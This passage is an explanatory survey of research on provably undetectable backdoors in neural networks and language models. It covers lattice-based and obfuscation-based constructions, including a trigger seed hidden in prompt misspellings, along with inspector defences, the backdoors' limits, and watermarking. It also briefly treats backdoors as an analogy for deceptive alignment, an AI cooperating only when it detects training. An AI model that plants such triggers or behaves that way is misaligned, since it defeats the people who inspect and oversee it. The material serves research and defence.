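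Bruna and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximately solving certain problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two points of the grid. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) gives a non-quantum version of this result, though for lattices of fewer dimensions. The results cover every lattice, including the hardest ones, so unlike NP-completeness, they provide a way to get from worst-case hardness to random instances that are hard to solve and come with a known secret.

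The noise is essential, because Bruna and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for CLWE without it. The layers must therefore have some thickness, so the key reverses each unit's output only approximately. This is why the backdoor theorem assumes that the final sum is never too close to zero on valid inputs.

The layers must also be close together, which means γ must be large. If γ is small, a simple measurement of how much the cloud varies in each direction reveals the secret direction. The hardness proof requires γ to be at least 2√n in n dimensions, and with layers that close together the measurement no longer works efficiently. Some existing detectors look for this kind of unusual variation, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that these detectors can't find the pancakes unless they also solve the lattice problems.

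To prove that no efficient detector exists, suppose we had one. Someone gives us points from either a round cloud or a layered one, and we have to determine which. We use the points as the weights of the hidden units, train the final sum in the usual way, and run the detector on the finished network. This procedure is exactly honest training if the cloud was round and exactly tampered training if it was layered. We could therefore use the detector's verdict to identify the cloud, and so to solve the lattice problems.

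This argument works for any training data and any efficient method of training the final sum, even if the inspector can see all the weights and data. The theorem assumes that at least one of two standard lattice problems is hard even for quantum computers.

An inspector with unlimited time could still detect the tampering by searching for a key. These networks have more hidden units than input coordinates, so a single key is extremely unlikely to fit all the units if they were chosen honestly at random. In Dual EC, by contrast, a key exists even if the designer was honest.

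### Sparse PCA

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor, based on a different problem, for a network of ReLU units. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction in which a cloud of points spreads out most. In the detection version of *Sparse PCA*, we receive n random points in d dimensions and must decide whether the cloud has variance 1 in every direction or variance 1 + θ along one secret direction that involves only k of the d coordinates.

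With unlimited time, we could examine every set of k coordinates. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (Brennan and Bresler, 2019) reports that this search succeeds once θ is around √(k log d / n), but that the best known efficient tests need θ to be around k/√n. With a million points in a million dimensions and k = 500, these thresholds are about 0.08 and 0.5, ignoring constant factors. If θ lies between them, the data contain enough evidence to settle the question, but nobody knows how to extract it efficiently.

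Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, gave evidence that this gap is unavoidable. A central step of the exhaustive search is NP-hard, but that only shows it is hard for worst-case data, and the data here are random. So they used the *planted clique* problem, which also concerns random data. In a group of N people, each pair are friends with probability ½, and someone may then have secretly picked K people and made them all friends with one another. Many researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can tell whether this happened if K grows more slowly than √N. Berthet and Rigollet showed that a sufficiently good efficient test for a version of Sparse PCA would refute the conjecture. Brennan and Bresler later showed that even a weaker form of the conjecture rules out better efficient tests when the secret direction involves few enough coordinates.

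In the backdoored ReLU network, the hidden weights have extra variance along a secret direction. The network approves an input if the average output of its hidden units is above a threshold. Adding a multiple of the secret direction to an input raises this average above the threshold, so the backdoor can turn a refusal into an approval but not the reverse. As with the pancakes, a detector for tampered networks would solve the underlying problem.

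### What the key is worth

The definition of an undetectable backdoor doesn't require the key to give its owner any power that outsiders lack, so outsiders might be able to flip the classifier's answers just as easily. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the 2022 paper doesn't examine this possibility. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with observing that, in the CLWE-based construction, outsiders can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than those the owner makes with the key.

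By a rough calculation, adding a random vector of Euclidean length 1 to the input changes each hidden unit's t by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1. That is a full period of the cosine, so the units' outputs are scrambled and the new classification is close to a coin toss. An outsider who can run the network therefore needs only a few attempts to flip its answer. The key is much longer than this random vector. Its length is twice the square root of the number of coordinates it changes, so a key that changes 100 coordinates has length 20.

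Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their backdoor needs far smaller changes than naturally occurring adversarial examples do. But they based this comparison on general results about classifiers in many dimensions, and these networks are much more fragile than those results suggest. The tampering is still undetectable, and the key still has some value because it works on the first attempt, even for a loan applicant with no access to the bank's classifier. However, the backdoor adds little to the danger that an honest network of this kind already poses.

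The ReLU backdoor has a similar problem. Goldwasser and colleagues state that the tampering is undetectable when θ is a constant, the network has about d hidden units, and the key changes at most about √d coordinates. The thresholds in Brennan and Bresler don't support this. If k is well below √d, then k/√n shrinks towards zero as the network grows, and known efficient tests eventually detect any fixed θ. A smaller θ avoids detection but requires a larger change to the input, of length more than 1/θ. With a million units, a million coordinates and k = 100, θ must be below about 0.1, so the change must be longer than 10, while ordinary inputs have length 1. The average output of an honest network's hidden units is proportional to the length of the input, so a change that long would work on an honest network too, and anyone could get an approval by making the input longer. Goldwasser and colleagues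 present this construction as an illustration and did not try to optimise it.

These weaknesses also affect what the results imply for *robustness*, the absence of adversarial examples within a given distance. Suppose some training method produced robust networks, and an efficient verifier could prove most of them robust. The verifier could never prove a backdoored network robust, because such a network has an adversarial example near every input, so it could be used to detect backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle to certifying robustness. The reasoning is sound, but the cosine networks don't provide an example, because even the honest ones aren't robust at the relevant distance. The signature backdoor does apply to robust networks, but it defeats only verifiers that can't inspect the network's internals.

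### How far the theorems reach

The signature theorem covers every model, but the white-box theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer whose random weights never change. Deep networks adjust all their weights during training, which might erase a pattern in the starting values. In Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, the machine learning researcher Aleksander Mądry says that cascading effects in networks with many layers make proofs much harder. The 2022 paper's coauthor Or Zamir suggests starting from the provable constructions and adapting them to deep networks by experiment.

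The white-box theorems also rely on a precisely specified honest process. The customer expects weights from a normal distribution, and the proof shows that the tampered weights look as if they came from it. An already trained model has fixed weights, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that nobody has a formula for their distribution. This makes undetectability harder to prove, but it also leaves the inspector without a clear standard of comparison. That paper and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extend claims of undetectability to modern image classifiers, under different assumptions and based partly on experiments.

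Like most results in cryptography, these theorems describe what happens as the security parameter grows, without establishing how large it must be in practice. The maker of a cosine network can make the key less conspicuous by having it change fewer input coordinates, but the layers and the problem that hides them then exist in only that many dimensions. If an input has a million coordinates and the key changes 100 of them, the backdoor is only as secure as a 100-dimensional instance of CLWE. The theorem allows such a key but doesn't guarantee that 100 dimensions are enough to hide the backdoor.

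The cosine backdoor can also be copied, unlike one built on signatures. Activation adds the same key to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after activation can subtract one from the other to get the key, then use it on any other input. An inspector could recover the key the same way and check it against every hidden unit, which would prove the tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a natural training procedure can have a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. They considered obfuscation, which scrambles a program's code without changing what it does, but found its guarantees too weak to make a backdoor white-box undetectable.

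## Obfuscated programs, and catching a backdoor when it is used

If a maker could *obfuscate* a program perfectly, an inspector would learn nothing more from reading the scrambled code than from running it. The signed version of the payment program would then be as safe from inspectors who read its code as it is from black-box testers.

This is false, although Rice's theorem and the hardness of 3-SAT make it seem plausible by suggesting that the only useful thing to do with an arbitrary program is to run it.

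### Why perfect obfuscation is impossible

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2001) defines ideal obfuscation as a *virtual black box*. If an efficient algorithm can compute something from the obfuscated program, some efficient algorithm must also be able to compute it with only black-box access to the program. The paper proves that no obfuscator achieves this for every program.

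The argument starts with two programs that share two secret random strings, α and β. Program C outputs β if its input is α, and zeros otherwise. Program D takes another program as input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β. Anyone who has both programs, however scrambled, can run D on C and get 1. If C is replaced with a program that always outputs zeros, D will almost certainly output 0, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. A black-box tester has no code for C to give to D, so it can't tell the cases apart without guessing α.

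The proof works because other programs can take even a scrambled program's code as input and run it. Barak and colleagues then combine C and D into one program. Assuming one-way functions exist, they also construct programs whose original code anyone can recover from any rewritten version, although black-box testers can't learn even one bit of it.

Like Rice's theorem, this result is about all programs, but it helps the inspector. It doesn't show that any particular backdoor is visible, and Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived.

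### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also suggested weaker goals, the most important of which is *indistinguishability obfuscation*, or iO. It applies to *circuits*, which are programs built from simple logic gates, with a fixed input length. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. For example, two such circuits might compute (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1. The obfuscated version wouldn't reveal which formula the programmer used, but iO doesn't guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden, because the obfuscated version might reveal anything the two circuits have in common.

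For years, every proposed construction of iO relied on hardness assumptions invented for the purpose, and cryptographers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, constructed iO from four assumptions that researchers had already studied for other reasons. The first is Learning With Errors, in which every equation may be slightly wrong. The second concerns similar equations, most of which are exactly right while a few are completely wrong. The third is that there are secure pseudorandom generators in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits. The fourth requires discrete logarithms to be hard, as Dual EC does, so a large quantum computer would break it, and Cini, Lai and Woo (2025), in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*, describe the construction as insecure against quantum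 attack.

Obfuscated programs are too slow to be practical. Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, wrote that pretty simple calculations would take multiple days, and more detailed estimates are far longer. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, last revised in June 2026, made one slow step at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. They estimate that this step now takes less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the time needed to run an obfuscated program once, so even if the step took only a nanosecond, the whole run would take more than 10¹⁶ years.

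Existing code implements only parts of the scheme. *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* (Suegami, 2025) listed the code's limits, including that it hides a fixed key instead of a whole circuit. *Machina iO*, the 2026 roadmap from PSE, a team at the Ethereum Foundation, put the project at 10% complete and set a target of obfuscating programs with at least 64 input bits. Programs with very short inputs don't need iO, because the maker can hand over a table of all the outputs. A table for 16 bits has 65,536 entries, but nobody could store one for 64 bits, and even a small picture contains thousands of bits. *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (Suegami and Bottazzi, 2025) describes the missing pieces as technically concrete, provided that its newer lattice assumptions hold.

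### Hiding a backdoor in an obfuscated network

A backdoored model and a clean one give different outputs on the trigger, so iO alone doesn't promise to make them look alike. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, get around this with a pseudorandom generator that stretches a seed to twice its length. Suppose the seed has 128 bits. We can get from a clean model to a backdoored one in two changes, neither of which an efficient inspector can detect:

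1. Add a branch that takes over if the generator, run on certain bits of the input, outputs a stored 256-bit string. If the maker chose the string truly at random, the chance that any seed produces it is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The branch is then almost certainly dead, and the model behaves exactly like the clean one. By the definition of iO, the two look alike once obfuscated.
2. Replace the random string with the generator's output on a secret seed. No efficient test can tell such an output from a random string, but now the branch works for anyone who knows the seed.

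The maker trains a network as usual, converts it into a circuit, adds the branch, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. The seed goes in the least significant bits of the input, where it barely changes the input values. The branch also requires a signature on the rest of the input, as in the signed version of the payment program.

This backdoor is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, the combination Goldwasser and colleagues left open, and it works with any training method. But Kalavasis and colleagues get this result by assuming a different honest process, in which honest makers obfuscate their models too. Because iO's guarantee covers only circuits of equal size, honest makers must also pad their models to leave room for a branch they don't use.

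Honest companies might want to obfuscate programs to protect, for example, trade secrets or private training data. Kalavasis and colleagues compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as machine code without the source. They also mention the alternative of keeping a language model on the company's own servers and letting customers only query it. Given the overheads above, no honest maker obfuscates networks with iO today, so an obfuscated network would stand out. Obfuscation can hide what a program does without hiding that it has been obfuscated, and a recipient may refuse the program for that reason alone.

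Kalavasis and colleagues extend the method to language models. Text has no least significant bits in which to hide the seed, so they assume that the attacker can hide it in the wording of a prompt, for instance by using typing errors, with a correct spelling standing for 0 and a misspelling for 1. Anyone who learns the seed can copy this version of the attack. A recipient could defeat it by correcting the spelling of every prompt, or defeat the original version by adding a little noise to every input. Kalavasis and colleagues accept this but expect that modified attacks could get past such defences. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

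### Flagging a trigger as it arrives

Recognising a trigger when someone uses it is sometimes easy. In the hashed version of the payment program, the inspector can block any request that takes the extra branch. Christiano and colleagues ask when it is possible in general. They consider functions that give yes-or-no answers and belong to a known class, such as all circuits up to a certain size, and define a game with four steps:

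1. The attacker, who knows the inspector's method, chooses how likely each input is and picks an original function from the class.
2. A random draw from those inputs determines the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function from the same class. It must disagree with the original on the trigger, and the two may disagree on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the inspector receives the original function with a new random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger. The inspector can read the function and draw more random inputs, but never sees the other function, and must say which case it is.

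The class is *ε-defendable* with a given confidence if some method wins at least that often against every attacker.

A simple class of functions shows why the order of the steps matters. Each function is a lock that opens for exactly one n-bit code. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing the original lock, they could choose the lock that opens for the trigger, then replace it with one that opens for another random code. Whether or not the attacker had replaced the lock, the inspector would receive a lock with a random code and an unrelated random input, so the two cases would look identical.

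Under the actual rules, the attacker has to choose the original lock before the random trigger is drawn. The trigger almost certainly doesn't open that lock, so the backdoored lock has to open for it. The inspector can therefore reject any input that opens the lock, and will be wrong only if a random input opens an honest lock, and the chance of that is 1 in 2ⁿ.

This rule suits an attacker whose method must work for whatever input comes up. It is less realistic for one who can look for a convenient input, so a defence that succeeds in the game may fail against that attacker.

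### With unlimited computing power

How well the inspector can do depends on how flexible the class is. Its *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number d such that the functions in the class produce all 2ᵈ patterns of yes and no on some set of d inputs. For example, the class of rules that each refuse every payment above some limit has VC dimension 1. Some of these rules approve a given amount and others refuse it, but none refuses the smaller of two amounts and approves the larger.

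Christiano and colleagues prove that the inspector can always achieve a confidence of at least 1 − 15dε, and that some attacker can hold any inspector to at most 1 − ½(d − 1)ε. If either expression is below ½, the bound is ½. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, the best method's failure rate is somewhere between about 0.05% and 1.5%. If it changes one answer in a thousand, the inspector can do little better than guess.

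The attacker's side of this result relies on inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible. If the original function's answers on them form a random pattern, changing one answer gives another random pattern, so the inspector cannot tell that anything changed. The attacker can give d − 1 of these inputs a probability of ε each. The inspector then has to guess in a fraction (d − 1)ε of games, and loses half of those.

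The inspector relearns the function from examples. To do this, the inspector draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs and records the suspect function's outputs. The chance that the original and backdoored functions disagree on at least one of these inputs is at most one in five. A standard prediction method then uses the examples to estimate the correct output for the suspicious input. The inspector repeats this many times with new examples and rejects the input if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's output. This works because a function with a very rare exception is unusual in its class, and relearning it from ordinary examples tends to lose the exception.

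### With efficient methods only

The prediction method in that proof takes exponential time, but for some classes an efficient method can replace it. A class is *efficiently learnable* if an efficient algorithm, given random inputs and their answers, can with high probability find a rule that is right on nearly all inputs. Christiano and colleagues show that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable if ε is small enough.

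For circuits of polynomial size, they prove that efficient defence is impossible if one-way functions and iO exist. The attacker first obfuscates a circuit that uses a secret key to compute a random-looking bit for each input. Once the trigger is known, the attacker *punctures* the key. The punctured key still gives the right bit for every other input, but reveals nothing useful about the bit for the trigger. The attacker then builds a new circuit containing the punctured key and the wrong bit for the trigger, and obfuscates that circuit.

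The proof uses a third circuit that contains the punctured key and the correct bit for the trigger. This circuit behaves exactly like the original, so iO makes the two look alike. Changing the stored bit to the wrong one is also undetectable, because the correct bit looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key. No efficient inspector can therefore detect the backdoor noticeably better than by guessing, even when given both the circuit and the trigger.

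An inspector with unlimited time would almost never lose this game. The VC dimension of a class can't exceed the number of bits needed to describe one of its functions. Suppose the obfuscated circuits are a trillion bits long and take 128-bit inputs, all equally likely. The backdoor changes one answer in 2¹²⁸, so by the theorem the best method fails less than once in 10²⁵ games. The inspector could, for instance, run the circuit on every input and find a key that explains every answer except the one for the trigger. The function and the input together contain nearly conclusive evidence, but no efficient method can extract it.

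The attack depends on an original function that is itself obfuscated and whose outputs look random. The rules allow this because the attacker chooses the original, but few customers would buy such a program. The theorem rules out an efficient defence that works for all circuits, but one might still exist for a narrower class. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether one exists even for circuits with very few layers of gates.

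Small decision trees do have a defence that needs very little computation when all inputs are equally likely. A *decision tree* asks about one bit of the input at a time, and each answer leads to another question or to a final verdict. The inspector runs the tree on the suspicious input and counts the questions. For a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, rejecting any input that takes 17 or more different questions gives 99% confidence, as long as ε is below one in ten billion.

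A random input rarely takes that many questions. It reaches any particular endpoint 17 questions deep with probability 1 in 131,072, so all such endpoints together account for less than 1% of inputs. On the trigger, the original tree probably takes few questions, so the backdoored tree must take many. This is because the two trees give different answers on every input that matches the trigger on all the bits either tree checks, and if both took few questions, there would be far too many such inputs. The plain version of the payment program has the same weakness, because it has to check all 64 bits of the secret number before making its exception.

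This defence looks at how the program reached its answer, without relearning anything. Christiano and colleagues call this approach *mechanistic*. A natural way to extend it to other circuits, looking for gates that receive an unusual combination of signals, can fail. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor on a single input in which every gate receives each possible combination on at least one in eight random inputs. No single gate therefore receives an unusual combination when the trigger arrives, and the inspector would have to rewrite the formula first or look at more than one gate at a time.

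Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it detects signs of training. They point out that nobody draws the trigger at random in this case. They also distrust defences based on relearning here, because a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive behaviour. But the inspector might have the full record of training, which could be enough to find the trigger even in an obfuscated model. In the attack on circuits, an inspector who had the original key could compute the correct bit for each input and compare it with the circuit's output.

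## A neural network backdoor that combines statistical and computational hiding

Obfuscation hides a backdoor only among other obfuscated models, and nobody ships those. The backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues published in July 2026 needs no obfuscation and works in networks with many layers. Its presence is hidden statistically, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power can hardly tell whether the maker tampered with the network. Such an inspector could still find a working key, because the key is hidden only computationally, but an efficient inspector can't find one, provided certain lattice problems are hard.

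### A change that barely affects the output

The result covers networks with three features:

1. The first layer turns n inputs into m weighted sums, with m much smaller than n. The weights are random numbers from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and training never changes them.
2. The later layers, which training can change freely, must roughly preserve distances. They can't bring distant points very close together or push close points far apart.
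3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values 0 to 255 in a digital picture.

Random compression of this kind is a standard way to shrink data, because it roughly preserves the distances between typical inputs.

The backdoor key is a vector z, a list of n numbers that are each +1 or −1. The maker arranges the first layer so that all m weighted sums of z are almost exactly zero. Adding z to an input adds z's sums to the input's own sums, so the first layer's output hardly changes, and the later layers don't magnify the difference. This works for every input, and also for multiples of z, since adding 50z changes the sums only 50 times as much as adding z.

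Suppose a bank's network condenses each payment request into a short list of numbers, and the bank raises an alarm if that list is far from the lists for the customer's earlier requests. Someone who knows z can add a large multiple of it to an ordinary request, changing every number in the request, without triggering the alarm.

The key's holder can change an input along z with little effect on the network's answer, but can't choose that answer. This is less control than the key in the loan classifier gives, which could turn a refusal into an approval. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a maker could plant stronger control.

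### Planting the vector

Starting from a finished random layer, the maker would have no efficient way to find a good z. So the maker chooses z first, at random, and then builds the layer around it, one row of n weights at a time:

1. Draw an honest row of random weights and compute its weighted sum of z, which typically has a size of about √n.
2. Draw a target for this sum that is very close to zero.
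3. Move every weight in the row by the same small amount, up or down according to the signs in z, so that the sum equals the target.

The adjustment is typically about 1/√n per weight, where n is the number of inputs. With 784 inputs that is about 0.036, which is hard to notice in weights with a standard deviation of 1.

Honest layers nearly always contain such vectors too. For a single row of 20 weights, there are about a million ways to put a plus or minus sign in front of each weight, and most of the resulting totals lie between −9 and 9. By chance, we can expect one pair of totals, equal except for sign, to lie within about a hundred-thousandth of zero. With m rows of n weights, the same choice of signs has to work for every row, so the 2ⁿ choices can only bring all the sums down to about 2^(−n/m) of their usual size.

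The cutoff is sharp. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron*, studied a version in which the weights are also +1 or −1. They proved that, for a fixed ratio of m to n, nearly every large layer has such a vector if the required closeness to zero is slightly looser than the cutoff, and nearly none does if it is slightly stricter.

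### How little the tampering changes

Let N(A) be the number of suitable vectors in a first layer A. Tampering multiplies each layer's honest probability by N(A) divided by the average of N. For example, the maker could have produced a layer with three suitable vectors from three different choices of z, so the multiplier is three times as large as for a layer with one. Tampering never produces a layer with no suitable vectors.

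In Dual EC, every possible Q had exactly one matching key, so this factor was always 1 and the two distributions were identical. Here the number of matching keys varies from layer to layer, and the total variation distance depends on how much it varies. If the number were always within 10% of its average, the distance would be at most 0.05.

Bogdanov and colleagues bound the variation by comparing pairs of candidate vectors. Two candidates that agree in most positions tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the count vary more, but such pairs are rare. Most pairs agree in about half their positions and are nearly independent, yet there are so many of them that their weak correlations cause most of the variation. The resulting distance between honest and tampered layers is about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor.

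This part of the theorem needs no hardness assumption. It also extends from the first layer to the whole network, because honest and dishonest makers train the later layers in the same way, and that training can't add evidence of tampering that the first layer doesn't contain.

The bound can't be much improved, because a simple test comes close to it. Planting z removes nearly all of each row's component along z, which makes the weights slightly smaller overall. In an untampered layer, the squares of all the weights add up to about mn, with a standard deviation of √(2mn). In a tampered layer, the expected sum is lower by about m. An inspector can compute the sum quickly, and Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this test has an advantage of order √(m/n).

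That advantage shrinks as n/m grows, but it isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense, so the backdoor doesn't meet the definition that Goldwasser and colleagues use. It still fools inspectors with unlimited computing power nearly all the time, which their backdoor doesn't do.

### Why outsiders can't find the vector

An outsider with unlimited time could try all 2ⁿ choices of signs and would find a working key in nearly any network of this kind, whether or not someone planted a backdoor in it.

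A layer that compresses n inputs to m sums always has directions in which the inputs can change without changing the sums. If the inputs could be any real numbers, ordinary linear algebra would find such a direction quickly, without a search. Rounding the direction to whole numbers makes the sums change, which is why the theorem requires whole-number inputs from a limited range. Rounding matters less as the range gets wider.

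Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, worked out how small efficient methods can make the sums. One method takes the inputs in order and chooses each sign to keep the running totals small, which reduces the sums to roughly √(m/n) of their usual size. With 10,000 inputs and 250 sums, that is about a sixth, while vectors exist that reduce the sums to about a trillionth. Allowing whole numbers from −B to B in place of signs improves efficient outsiders' results by a factor of roughly B.

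*Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) gives evidence, through a reduction, that no efficient method does much better. Suppose we had a fast method for finding good signs for random layers, and wanted a short step between two points of some lattice. We could take many random steps and record where each one ends relative to the nearby lattice points. If the steps are long enough, these positions look random whatever the lattice, so we can use them as the weights of a random layer. The method then finds signs for which the positions nearly cancel. Adding up the original steps with the same signs brings us very close to a lattice point, and a small correction gives a short lattice step. The same method would therefore let us find short steps quickly in every lattice, including the hardest. Bogdanov and colleagues state the assumption as the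 hardness of Learning With Errors.

The requirement that later layers preserve distances also belongs to this half of the argument. The backdoor works as long as those layers don't magnify small differences. But if they could also shrink large differences, an outsider might find two distant inputs with nearly the same output without knowing anything about z. In a classifier with ten output values, the vector would still work and the tampering would be just as hard to detect, but the key might give its holder little advantage over an outsider.

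This rules out many common designs. An ordinary ReLU unit outputs zero for every negative sum, so it can erase differences. The theorem uses leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative sums by a small fraction, often 0.01. The later layers also can't compress their inputs. The first layer must stay frozen, but the makers of most modern networks train every layer.

### What the key is worth

Bogdanov and colleagues define the *strength* of the backdoor as the smallest difference in output that an efficient outsider can achieve between two distinct inputs, divided by the largest difference in output between an input and the same input with z added. A strength above 1 means that the key's owner can produce closer outputs than an efficient outsider can. This requirement addresses the weakness of the earlier cosine networks, where outsiders could do better than the owner.

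Ignoring smaller factors, the theorem guarantees a strength of about 2^(n/m)/√(nm) for n inputs and m sums, divided by the factor by which the later layers can distort distances. For 10,000 inputs and 250 sums, the formula gives about 700 million before that division. Each layer of leaky ReLU units with the usual 1% setting can reduce the guarantee by a factor of 100, so five layers could leave no useful guarantee. A million inputs and 1,000 sums give about 10²⁹⁶, enough for more than a hundred such layers.

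### The demonstration is too small for the theorem

To demonstrate the backdoor, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. The first layer reduces each picture's 784 pixels to 256 sums. The network produces an *embedding*, a list of numbers meant to be similar for similar pictures. A simple classifier using these lists identifies the type of clothing about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models.

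In their example, they add a multiple of z to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture's embedding is much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's embedding is. To leave room for the change, they first make all the pictures greyer, which lowers the classifier's accuracy to about 86.5%.

The theorem guarantees very little at this size. √(m/n) is 0.57, and the bound on the distance also contains an unspecified constant, so the bound doesn't rule out easy detection. By a rough calculation, the sum-of-squares test is right about 58% of the time on a single network. The best possible test would be right about 59% of the time if the maker required no more of z than honest layers can provide.

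The formula for strength gives about 0.02, which is too low to guarantee the key's owner any advantage. The lattice argument doesn't apply here either, because it requires n to be much larger than m log m, which is about 1,400. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan state that their proof doesn't cover layers in which m and n grow in proportion, and they leave that case open.

Bogdanov and colleagues measured the strength separately, on single layers with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 sums. They compared the planted vector with the best vectors that three efficient methods found. The planted vector's sums were 190 million to 390 million times smaller than those of the best vector found this way. They put the strength at roughly 10⁹.

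To get such a large advantage, Bogdanov and colleagues required far more cancellation than honest layers contain. The probability that an honest layer with 100 inputs and 10 sums has a vector that cancels this well is below 1 in 10⁶⁰. An inspector with unlimited time could therefore search for such a vector and be almost certain whether the layer had been tampered with. They acknowledge that honest and tampered models are no longer statistically indistinguishable when the cancellation is this extreme.

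Staying within the statistical theorem's range would have removed nearly all the advantage at these sizes. By a rough calculation, a planted vector no better than the best in an honest layer would beat the outsiders by a factor of about 13 with 10 sums, do slightly worse than them with 20, and do three times worse with 30. So the experiments don't show a backdoor that is both strong and statistically hidden, which would require a much larger n/m.

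Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the extreme version may still be computationally indistinguishable from honest layers, which would put it in the same class as the cosine backdoor. But the sum-of-squares test is efficient and works no matter how extreme the cancellation is, so at most it could be true that no efficient test does much better. The researchers also checked whether the rows of a tampered layer were normally distributed and found nothing unusual, but this is weak evidence because the check isn't designed to detect a planted direction.

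Asking for too much cancellation is also risky, because the planted vector then stands out so clearly that LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, can recover it. Bogdanov and colleagues tested LLL on layers with up to 50 inputs to find how much cancellation was safe. They expect rounding errors to defeat LLL on larger layers, but an attacker could reduce those errors by computing with more digits. They didn't report tests of stronger lattice methods, so the figure of 10⁹ measures the key's value only against a few particular algorithms.

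### Many models from one maker

The trace in one model is small but not negligible, so an inspector can accumulate evidence from several. *Rényi divergence* makes it easy to calculate how much. It uses the ratio of each possible artifact's probability under tampering to its probability under honest production. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average of the squared ratio over honest artifacts. It is zero if the tampered and honest processes are identical.

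If a maker produces several models independently, their ratios multiply and the logarithms add, so ten models have exactly ten times the divergence of one. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves this additivity in general. The total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence.

For this backdoor, the ratio is N(A) divided by its average, and the divergence of one model is roughly m/(2n) when n is much larger than m. To be right 90% of the time, an inspector needs a total variation distance of 0.8, which requires a total divergence of at least 1.28. That takes at least about 2.6 × n/m models. The sum-of-squares test, applied to all the models together, reaches 90% with about 13 × n/m models, so the best test needs a number between these two.

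| Inputs and sums in the first layer | √(m/n) | Strength by the formula, before later layers | Success of the sum-of-squares test on one model | Models needed for 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 and 256 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 58% | 7 to 40 |
| 10,000 and 250 | 0.16 | 7 × 10⁸ | 52% | 100 to 530 |
| 1,000,000 and 1,000 | 0.03 | 10²⁹⁶ | 50.4% | 2,600 to 13,000 |

These rough figures ignore some small corrections and assume that the maker tampers with either every model or none. If a supplier sold a separately generated network to each of 1,000 customers and the customers pooled their networks, the pool would reveal the tampering in the second row but probably not in the third. A thousand copies of the same network would provide no more evidence than one.

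The maker must also choose a new vector for each model, just as the user of a one-time pad needs a new key for each message. Suppose four networks of the size used in the demonstration share the same z. Together, their first layers have 1,024 rows of weights for only 784 inputs, so the combined layer no longer compresses its input. If the cancellation is strong, an inspector can then use linear algebra to find z quickly, because it is the one direction in which all 1,024 sums are nearly zero.

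### Proving who made a model

Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a benign use of the same construction. A company that plants z in its own model can later reveal z to prove that it made the model. Anyone can check the claim by running the model on z and on a list of zeros and confirming that the outputs are nearly equal. Under the lattice assumption, nobody else can efficiently produce such a vector, even with all the weights. This is a rare case of conclusive evidence about what the maker knew, but it is available only if the maker chooses to reveal z.

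Showing the vector z works as proof only once, because anyone who has seen it can present it as their own. Bogdanov and colleagues propose using a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that you know a secret without revealing it. Such proofs are often slow, but the researchers expect this one to be practical because the check is simple.

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) had already proposed claiming ownership of a neural network through a backdoor. It also described the main difficulty, which is that a thief can slightly retrain a stolen model, changing its weights while keeping its accuracy. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that most later schemes claim to resist removal but offer little theoretical guarantee. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) does offer proofs for watermarking,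 user authentication and tracing leaked copies, but the proofs assume adversaries with black-box access, and a thief who has the model file has white-box access.

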